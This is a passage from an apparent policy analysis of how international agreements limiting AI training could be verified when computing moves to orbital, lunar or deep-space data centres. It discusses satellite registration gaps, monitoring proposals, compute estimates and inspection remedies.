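The United States and Japan took the general issue to the UN Security Council in a draft resolution that would have affirmed the Outer Space Treaty's ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit and called on states not to develop weapons designed for that purpose. That call went further than the treaty, which does not clearly prohibit a state from developing such a weapon on the ground. Even if the American account is correct, Cosmos 2553 itself was probably lawful.

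Russia and China proposed an amendment that would have extended the call to all weapons in space. It failed on 24 April 2024, with seven votes for, seven against and one abstention. The Council then voted on the original draft. Thirteen members supported it, China abstained, and Russia vetoed it. Russia brought its own draft on weapons in space to a vote on 20 May, and that also failed by seven votes to seven with one abstention.

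The United States treated the veto as revealing, since Russia had refused to reaffirm a rule it said it was obeying. Russia replied that the draft was a political manoeuvre and that a ban limited to weapons of mass destruction was too narrow. Neither position is much evidence about the satellite. The Council did not investigate Cosmos 2553, ask to see the intelligence or send anyone to examine the hardware, and Russia could have vetoed a resolution that ordered any of these steps.

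### Evidence that governments cannot publish

Governments that discover a satellite's hidden function usually learn of it from sources such as intercepted messages, stolen documents or informants, rather than from photographs. Publishing the evidence may expose the source and end its usefulness, but without the evidence other governments have to decide whether to trust the accuser. They may reasonably be cautious, especially if the accuser is a rival of the accused.

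The United States has used intelligence to support accusations at the Security Council, with mixed results. In October 1962 the US ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, showed the Council aerial photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, and delegates could see the missile sites for themselves. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell used satellite images and intercepted conversations to argue that Iraq had banned weapons. Delegates had to rely on the American interpretation of trucks and buildings, and the central claims were wrong. An accusation about orbital computing would be more like Powell's, because any photograph would show an ordinary-looking satellite.

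A government can reduce the risk of exposing a secret source by using what it learns to direct others to public evidence. If an informant revealed that a supposed relay satellite was a data centre, the government could ask several companies to photograph the satellite and measure its heat, then publish their findings without mentioning the informant. This works if the hidden function requires unusual hardware, such as radiators far too large for a relay, but not if the owner has admitted to running a data centre and is lying only about the customer.

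A state can also share its evidence in private briefings. Allies can often see more of it under existing secrecy agreements, and their support makes an accusation more credible. But their support is least persuasive to states outside the alliance, whose votes may be needed.

### Proposals to pool the evidence

Shared monitoring could make states less dependent on the word of a few powerful countries. France proposed an International Satellite Monitoring Agency at the UN General Assembly's special session on disarmament in 1978. A group of UN experts studied the idea and described an agency that would first interpret images supplied by states, then build its own ground stations to receive data directly, and finally operate its own satellites.

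The agency France proposed would mainly have observed Earth, to help verify arms agreements and monitor crises, so it would have needed different equipment to examine objects in orbit. The experts estimated that the agency would cost well under 1% of the world's annual military spending, which was affordable for the world as a whole but a large sum for a UN body. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had most of the relevant satellites, opposed the plan. They had little to gain from giving others an independent view, and without their images even the first stage would have been difficult.

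Canada studied the technical side in the 1980s in a series of studies called PAXSAT. PAXSAT A dealt with satellites that would observe other satellites, and PAXSAT B with monitoring forces on the ground. PAXSAT A was based on the idea that a satellite's visible features reveal its function. A weapon might need a large mirror, a particular power source or a great deal of fuel, and an inspector could look for these. The researchers designed the system around unclassified technology so that a group of countries could operate it without access to the superpowers' secrets.

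By the reasoning behind PAXSAT A, an inspecting satellite could identify a probable data centre from its large panels and radiators, but these would be the same for permitted and prohibited computing. The cost of inspection would also rise with the number of targets, because moving between very different orbits takes a lot of fuel. A handful of inspecting satellites could examine a few suspicious targets, but not a constellation of a million.

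Jakhu and colleagues propose "multilateral technical means", supported by an international data centre. States would combine data from existing civilian satellites instead of building a new fleet. Cameras in low orbit would watch launch sites for preparations. Weather satellites with infrared sensors might detect a rocket's hot exhaust, which is brightest at wavelengths between 2 and 5 micrometres. The researchers believe the publicity from a neutral system would deter states from breaking the registration rules.

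Timing is the main technical obstacle. The researchers estimate that observers would need an image every few minutes to catch a launch, but the geostationary weather satellites they considered produced one about every 15 minutes. A rocket can reach low orbit in about ten minutes, so a single weather satellite might miss it. Several satellites taking pictures at different times would do better, so the plan depends on cooperation. The researchers say the ability of civilian sensors to reliably detect the exhaust still needs to be examined.

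The plan would help most with completeness, because an undeclared launch would stand out. It would be less useful for a satellite launched openly with dozens of others, since the exhaust does not show how many payloads are on board or what they do. The data centre would have to track the objects after they separated and compare them with the UN Register.

Parts of this approach have precedents. The 1990 treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe recognised "multinational" as well as national technical means. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, an international data centre in Vienna collects and analyses signals from monitoring stations around the world and shares them with member states, even though the treaty has not entered into force. States decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test. The same division of labour would suit satellites, because rival governments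 may accept a common set of measurements more readily than an international official's verdict on what a satellite is for.

Trust would still be a problem if a few countries supplied most of the data. The United States has listed some of its own manoeuvring satellites as debris, and a shared catalogue based on American tracking could repeat the error. The centre would need to collect overlapping data from rivals, companies and amateur observers and publish any discrepancies. A contributor that left out its own satellites might then be exposed.

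Secrecy is harder to overcome because the sharpest images and most sensitive radar data come from military systems. Sharing them would reveal what those systems can and cannot see, which could help a state hide its satellites better. Governments would probably keep their best data and contribute the rest, so the centre might confirm the orbits of large satellites well but have difficulty explaining the few satellites that worried its members most.

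## Declared and undeclared computing tested against the rules

Even if rival states pooled all their tracking data, they would know much more about where satellites are than about what the satellites compute. How much this matters depends on what the states have agreed to limit.

### What an agreement would need to know

An agreement on computing would need to establish how much capacity each state has, where the machines are, and who owns them. A limit on total capacity could ignore what the owners use the machines for, but a ban on training very large AI models could not, because the same processors can train a model one month and answer customers' questions the next.

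Researchers have proposed ways to check such facts on the ground. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a limit on the number of operations in a training run. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure the chips stay there. The paper describes tracking chips as more promising than looking for data centres, because few companies make the chips and a developer could spread a training run over many sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows design information verification from the IAEA. Inspectors would compare a data centre with its plans to rule out hidden rooms of machines.

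Undeclared hardware is a harder problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way for an operator to prove that a declared cluster ran no undeclared jobs, but it does not cover undeclared clusters. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms and groups those for finding covert projects separately.

These methods are designed for buildings. Inspectors cannot install a camera in a satellite after launch or walk through it looking for hidden rooms. Disclosure proposals for orbital data centres also tend to leave out computing capacity. The Lowy Institute's list of facts that operators should make public includes satellite counts, manoeuvrability, spectrum use and dependence on ground stations, but not computing capacity. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), however, says that moving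 a meaningful share of new AI computing into space would be "a fairly big deal for AI governance and strategy".

Some checks would be easier in orbit than on the ground, where an owner can quietly move chips between buildings. Other states can track a satellite wherever it goes, and the chips aboard stay the same unless someone sends a servicing mission. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) quotes SpaceX's head, Elon Musk, as saying that orbital computing would have "no ongoing operational or maintenance needs". If so, the number of processors counted before launch would remain an upper limit for the satellite's whole life.

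A large data centre would also be harder to hide in space. If each satellite could power 70 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips, a state would need about 143 satellites for 10,000 chips and more than 1,400 for 100,000. Other states would almost certainly detect that many large satellites in low orbit, although they might not recognise them as data centres.

### Starcloud-1 and the Three-Body satellites

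American and Chinese organisations have already launched satellites for AI computing, but neither project appears in the registration documents that the United Nations had listed by late February 2026.

The US company Starcloud launched Starcloud-1 on 2 November 2025. SatNOGS's *STARCLOUD-1*, a page in a public satellite database, describes a 60-kilogram satellite about the size of a small refrigerator, carrying the first H100 in space. The satellite is intended to do work such as spotting wildfires without first sending the data to Earth. Its international designation is 2025-248L, and trackers were still following it on 26 November 2026, after more than 5,900 orbits.

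The latest US submission on UNOOSA's 2026 list covers launches in May and June 2025, so it could not have included Starcloud-1. The United States may have registered the satellite since February. The missing entry is therefore not evidence of concealment.

China launched the first 12 satellites of its Three-Body Computing Constellation on 14 May 2025. The latest Chinese submission on UNOOSA's list covers launches in 2023, so these satellites have no entry there either. UNOOSA's page on China does not link to a national register that outsiders could check instead.

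Chinese state media published more than the Register would have required. CGTN's *China launches space computing satellite constellation* (2025), which the government posted on its website, names Zhejiang Lab as the project's leader. The lab aims for thousands of satellites that together perform 1,000 peta-operations per second (10¹⁸ operations per second). Xinhua's *China launches space computing satellite constellation* (2025) reports that the first 12 satellites have a combined speed of 5 peta-operations per second and 30 terabytes of storage.

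An H100 can perform about 2 peta-operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. If the Chinese figure refers to similar operations, the 12 satellites together match two or three H100s, which is too little to matter for training large models. The announcement is still a useful precedent, because China published the satellites' capacity within a day of launch and so did not treat such figures as secret in every case.

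China has also mentioned computing in an earlier registration. In the United Nations document on its 2023 launches, the entry for WonderJourney-1A describes an Earth-observation satellite that uses "on-board intelligent processing technology". The entry names the organisations that own or operate the satellite but gives no figure for its processing capacity.

A US entry for Starcloud-1 would probably be less informative. The table compares a likely entry for Starcloud-1 with the entry for Tomorrow-S7, a weather satellite that the United States registered in the United Nations document for May and June 2025. The orbital figures for Starcloud-1 come from tracking data of November 2026.

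| Item | Tomorrow-S7, actual entry | Starcloud-1, likely entry |
|---|---|---|
| International designation | 2025-081B | 2025-248L |
| Date of launch | 22 April 2025 | 2 November 2025 |
| Nodal period | 96.13 minutes | About 94.6 minutes |
| Inclination | 45.39 degrees | About 45.40 degrees |
| Apogee | 576 km | About 501 km |
| Perigee | 571 km | About 494 km |
| General function | C | Probably C |

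Apart from the names, nothing in these entries would tell a reader which satellite watches the weather and which carries an AI processor.

### A training run on 400 satellites

Starcloud-1 would need nearly 8,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level above which a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report a training run. A fleet of larger satellites could do it in months. Suppose that each satellite has 100 kilowatts for computing, roughly what the solar arrays of the International Space Station produce, and that:

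- each H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the supporting equipment
- each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second
- the training software achieves 40% of that speed
- the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds

The satellite can then power about 70 chips. Over the run, it performs 70 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million operations, or about 2.4 × 10²³. About 400 such satellites would together reach 10²⁶.

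The H100 dates from 2022, and newer chips do more with the same electricity. A rack of 72 chips from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation uses about 120 kilowatts, or about 1.67 kilowatts per chip. The number of satellites also depends on the precision of the arithmetic, because chips work faster with shorter numbers.

| Assumption or result | H100, 16-bit | Blackwell, 16-bit | Blackwell, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
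| Chips per 100 kW satellite | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| Operations per second per chip | 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Operations per satellite in 100 days | 2.4 × 10²³ | 5.2 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Satellites needed for 10²⁶ operations | About 410 | About 190 | About 100 |

The assumption about power is more doubtful than the one about chips. SpaceX's 100 kilowatts per tonne is a projection, and early satellites may fall well short of it. If each satellite had 10 kilowatts, an operator using H100s would need about 4,100 satellites, still little more than a third of the present Starlink fleet.

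Satellites with enough chips may still be unable to train one model together. In ordinary training, every machine processes part of the data and then shares its results with the others before the next step begins. At a typical 16 bytes per parameter, training a model with 200 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) needs 3.2 terabytes of memory. A satellite with 70 H100s would have 5.6 terabytes, so it could hold a complete copy.

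The processors would spend most of their time waiting for data to move between satellites. If the fleet processed 16 million tokens, or fragments of words, in each step, the 400 satellites would finish the calculations in about 1.7 seconds. Each would then have to send roughly 800 gigabytes to combine its results with the others', which would take 64 seconds over a laser link of 100 gigabits per second.

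Operators could get round this by letting each satellite train alone for longer. If the satellites combined their results every 500 steps, they would compute for about 14 minutes and then communicate for one. The communication would lengthen the run by less than 8%, although training this way usually becomes less efficient as the number of participants grows. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that advances in distributed training will let many data centres effectively act as one. Satellites with ordinary laser links could probably do the same for some models, but nobody has shown that 400 of them could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations.

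Another solution is to fly the satellites close together, so that lasers can carry far more data between them. Google plans to do this in Project Suncatcher, with satellites only hundreds of metres apart. Such a formation would look odd to trackers, because relay satellites normally spread out to cover more of Earth. But computing satellites that communicate only every few minutes could spread out like relay satellites.

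None of this would appear on the UN Register. The entries for the 400 satellites could list the same orbits and the same letter C as entries for 400 relay satellites. The Register could also omit an orbital clue to computing. A satellite that computes continuously needs heavy batteries or constant sunlight, which it can get in a sun-synchronous orbit above the line between day and night. Most satellites that photograph the ground use sun-synchronous orbits that cross in mid-morning or early afternoon. The two kinds of orbit can differ only in the direction their planes face, which public tracking data include but registrations do not.

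### Five cases

The next table applies the register, licensing files, visits and observation to five ways of computing in space.

| Case | UN Register | Licensing files | Right to visit | Observation | Main unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared data-centre constellation | Satellites and orbits, often late | Purpose and plans, if public | None | Number, orbits and approximate power | Processors and use |
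| Processors in communications satellites | A true but uninformative entry | Mostly radio links | None | Little, unless power or heat seems excessive | Whether the satellites do any large-scale computing |
| Unregistered satellite | Nothing | Possibly a file | None | Existence, orbit and approximate power | Owner and purpose |
| Lunar facility | Launches, but not necessarily a location | Plans, if private and public | Article XII | Images from lunar orbit | Use |
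| Data centre in deep space | Launch and departure from Earth orbit | Plans, if private and public | None in free flight | The launch, then very little | Location, capacity and use |

The existing rules work best for a declared constellation. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) lists applications to regulators by Starcloud for up to 88,000 satellites, Blue Origin for 51,600 and SpaceX for a million. Other governments can compare these applications with the satellites they track, and would soon notice if a company launched twice as many as it had declared. Computing capacity is harder to estimate. An observer who measured a satellite's power correctly but assumed it had H100s working in 16-bit arithmetic, when it had Blackwell chips working in 8-bit, would underestimate its capacity by a factor of four.

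Processors inside communications satellites are much harder to find. Suppose an operator adds one H100 to each of 10,000 relay satellites. Together they would carry about as many chips as 143 data-centre satellites with 70 each. Each relay satellite would need only about four extra square metres of solar panel, which an observer could easily attribute to better radio equipment. Its registration as a communications satellite would still be accurate, and the operator might not have broken any rule.

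Such a fleet would be poorly suited to training large models. One H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough to train a model of at most about 5 billion parameters without splitting it between satellites. The fleet would be more useful for running small models that its owner had trained elsewhere. This risk might be acceptable under an agreement on training, but it would not be under an agreement on total capacity.

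The main difficulty with an unregistered satellite is telling concealment from delay. Starcloud-1 and the Three-Body satellites were both missing from the UN documents months after launch, although their owners had publicised them. A secret data centre would also have been missing. Tracking would reveal its orbit and the launch that carried it, which usually points to a launching state. That state could reply that the satellite belonged to a foreign customer and that the paperwork was still being prepared.

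A facility on the Moon is the only one of the five that foreign representatives may visit by right. They could count cabinets and look at the power supply, subject to the limits of Article XII. Most of the Moon has about two weeks of darkness at a time, so a large computing centre might use a nuclear reactor. This may lead to a separate disclosure, because UN principles of 1992 call on a launching state to publish a safety assessment before it launches a nuclear power source. The principles are not binding, but a government that published no assessment would have to explain why its reactor was an exception.

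A data centre in deep space would escape most of these checks. At 1.5 million km from Earth, it would look more than two million times fainter than it would at 1,000 km, because reflected light weakens with the square of the distance. After reporting that the data centre had left Earth orbit, the state would have no clear duty to say where it went. A visitor could invoke Article XII if the operator landed the data centre on an asteroid, but the treaty doesn't say how large a rock must be to count as a celestial body.

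Distance would be less of a problem for training a model than for answering customers' questions. An operator could load the training data before launch and collect only the finished model. In 2023 a NASA laser experiment sent data at 267 megabits per second from 31 million km away. At that rate, a 400-gigabyte model with 200 billion parameters would take less than four hours to send to Earth. The cost and the impossibility of repairs make such a project unlikely for now, and other states would still see the launch.

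### Adding computing to registrations

States could make declared computing easier to check by adding a few items to their registrations. The most useful would be the satellite's mass, the power available to its processors, the number and type of processors, and the names of any satellites that work with it as one computer.

They could start without a new treaty by using the voluntary part of UNOOSA's model form. Some national registers are already fairly detailed. For example, Denmark's registration of a student satellite, in ufsn.dk's *DISCO-2* (2026), describes the mission in full sentences and gives the operator's address and the expected year of re-entry. A licensing government could also make the computing items compulsory for its own companies. Only a duty on all states would require an amendment or a separate agreement.

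Power is probably the best item to begin with, because others can compare it with the size of the solar panels. They cannot check a chip count from outside, but the count would still help with processors in communications satellites, because an operator that hid them would have to make a false statement instead of a vague one. If an employee or supplier later revealed the true number, other governments could point to a specific contradiction.

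Companies would object that the figures reveal their costs and technology to competitors. Governments could partly meet this objection by asking for ranges, such as power to the nearest 50 kilowatts, and by delaying publication of the processor type. They should not accept that power must stay secret, since competitors can photograph the panels too. Registration would also not show later changes in software, so it suits a limit on capacity better than a limit on use.

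### Notice before launch

Advance notice would give observers time to prepare. It would help most with unregistered satellites and deep-space missions, because trackers could follow each payload from the moment it separated from the rocket. If a payload not listed in the notice appeared, the launching state would have to explain it within days, too soon to blame routine registration delays.

A state can send such notices voluntarily under Article XI, and members of the Hague Code of Conduct already notify each other of launches. Those notices would need to cover each payload, since one rocket may carry dozens of satellites for different customers. Some of the satellites launched with Starcloud-1 belonged to a commercial customer whose country was not public. A binding duty to list every payload would need a new agreement, though a launching state could impose it on its own rocket companies.

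Notices would also let others estimate the most computing a launch could add. At SpaceX's projected ratio of 100 kilowatts per tonne, a rocket that lifts 17 tonnes could carry at most 1.7 megawatts of computing, enough for about 1,200 H100s. The ratio might improve, so the estimates would need regular revision. But a verifier could add up the maximums for each state's launches without knowing what was inside any satellite, and concentrate on states whose totals were large enough to matter.

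Military agencies would resist describing secret payloads in advance. They could more easily agree to disclose the number and approximate mass of the payloads, but not their purpose. Companies often change launch dates and passenger lists at short notice, so the rules would have to allow corrections up to the last day.

### Inspection before launch

Inspectors at the factory or launch site could count processors directly, whether in a declared constellation, in communications satellites, or in equipment bound for the Moon or deep space. In 1988 the Soviet Union proposed placing inspectors at launch sites to look for weapons, which are easier to recognise than undeclared processors among permitted electronics. To find such processors, inspectors would need the satellite's plans and might have to see it before the manufacturer closed its panels. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes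 comparing buildings with their plans. Inspectors could adapt this method to satellites, checking for sealed equipment boxes instead of hidden rooms.

Existing law allows a state to invite foreign inspectors or send its own officials, but giving foreign inspectors a right to enter would require a new treaty, or at least a reciprocal agreement between the main launching states. A treaty among a few states could cover most computing satellites if it included the countries with the largest rockets.

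Nobody could inspect a million satellites individually, but inspectors could examine a random sample. Suppose an operator builds 10,000 satellites and puts undeclared processors in 1% of them. If inspectors examined 300, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If only ten satellites had undeclared processors, the chance would fall to about 26%. Sampling therefore works well against large-scale cheating, which a 400-satellite training run would require, but poorly when only a few satellites carry undeclared processors.

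The operator must not know in advance which satellites the inspectors will choose. After examining a satellite, the inspectors would have to seal it or watch it until launch, because a technician could otherwise add another box of processors overnight.

Manufacturers have a strong objection to inspection, because an inspector who can identify a rival company's processor can also learn how that company cools it and protects it from radiation. Inspectors could work from a restricted checklist and leave their cameras outside, but the evidence would be weaker. Military satellites would be even harder to inspect. Even an honest inspection would show only what hardware went into orbit, because the operator could upload a different program the next day.

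### Tamper-evident devices aboard

Continuing evidence of how a satellite's computers are used would have to come from the satellite itself. Vishal Sharma, a lawyer and AI governance advocate, argues in JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) that regulators cannot board an orbital server, so international law should require "cryptographically secured observer algorithms built into the hardware". Sharma's main concern is compliance with privacy laws, but similar devices could report on AI training.

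*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* mentions several approaches developed for data centres on the ground. Trusted execution environments are protected areas of a processor that can sign a statement about the program running there. Small chips could monitor traffic between a processor and its memory, and a tamper-proof enclosure could protect the whole accelerator. The paper itself proposes recording fingerprints of the data that enter and leave a cluster, so that investigators could later compare them with the jobs the operator declared.

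Physical tampering is a smaller problem in orbit than on the ground, because an operator has no practical way to open the satellite after launch. But inspectors cannot visit to check the monitoring device's seal, so the device must report by radio or laser. The operator controls the device's power and communications, and could switch it off and blame the failure on radiation. An agreement would have to specify what happens when a device stops reporting. It might require the operator to stop using that satellite's processors, and treat continued heat from the satellite as evidence of a breach.

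The monitoring would also have to cover every link between satellites. If an operator could send data through an unmonitored laser, the recorded fingerprints would describe only part of the job. Designers would have to build in the monitoring devices before launch, because satellites already in orbit could not be fitted with them. A rule adopted after a large constellation was in orbit might take years to have much effect, because monitored satellites would replace the older ones only gradually.

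Companies could install the devices voluntarily or as a condition of a licence. Foreign governments could demand the reports only under a new agreement, which would also have to say who builds the devices and who holds the cryptographic keys. A state would be reluctant to carry a rival's electronics on its satellites because the electronics might collect more data than the agreement allowed. Building the devices jointly would reduce this concern but not eliminate it.

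Of the remedies, this one deals most directly with later software changes, because the devices could report each new job as it ran. It would help with declared constellations, and with communications satellites or lunar facilities whose owners agreed to install the devices. It would not help with an unregistered satellite whose owner had left the device out.

### Military satellites

All four remedies face the objection that military satellites must remain secret. A blanket exemption for these satellites would let a government move undeclared computing to those under its defence ministry, but with no exemption the main military powers would probably stay out of the agreement.

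A counting rule might offer a compromise. A state could decline to describe a military satellite or open it to inspection, but the agreement would assume that all the satellite's visible power was used for computing and count it towards the state's limit. Earlier arms control agreements used similar assumptions. Under the SALT II treaty of 1979, if a type of launcher had launched a multiple-warhead missile in tests, every launcher of that type counted as holding one, whatever it held on a given day.

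The rule would overstate the computing of radar satellites, which use a lot of power for other purposes. Their owners would object, but the effect might be tolerable. A 20-kilowatt radar satellite would count as about 14 H100s, and a state would need about 2,000 of them to match the counted power of the 400 satellites in the training example.
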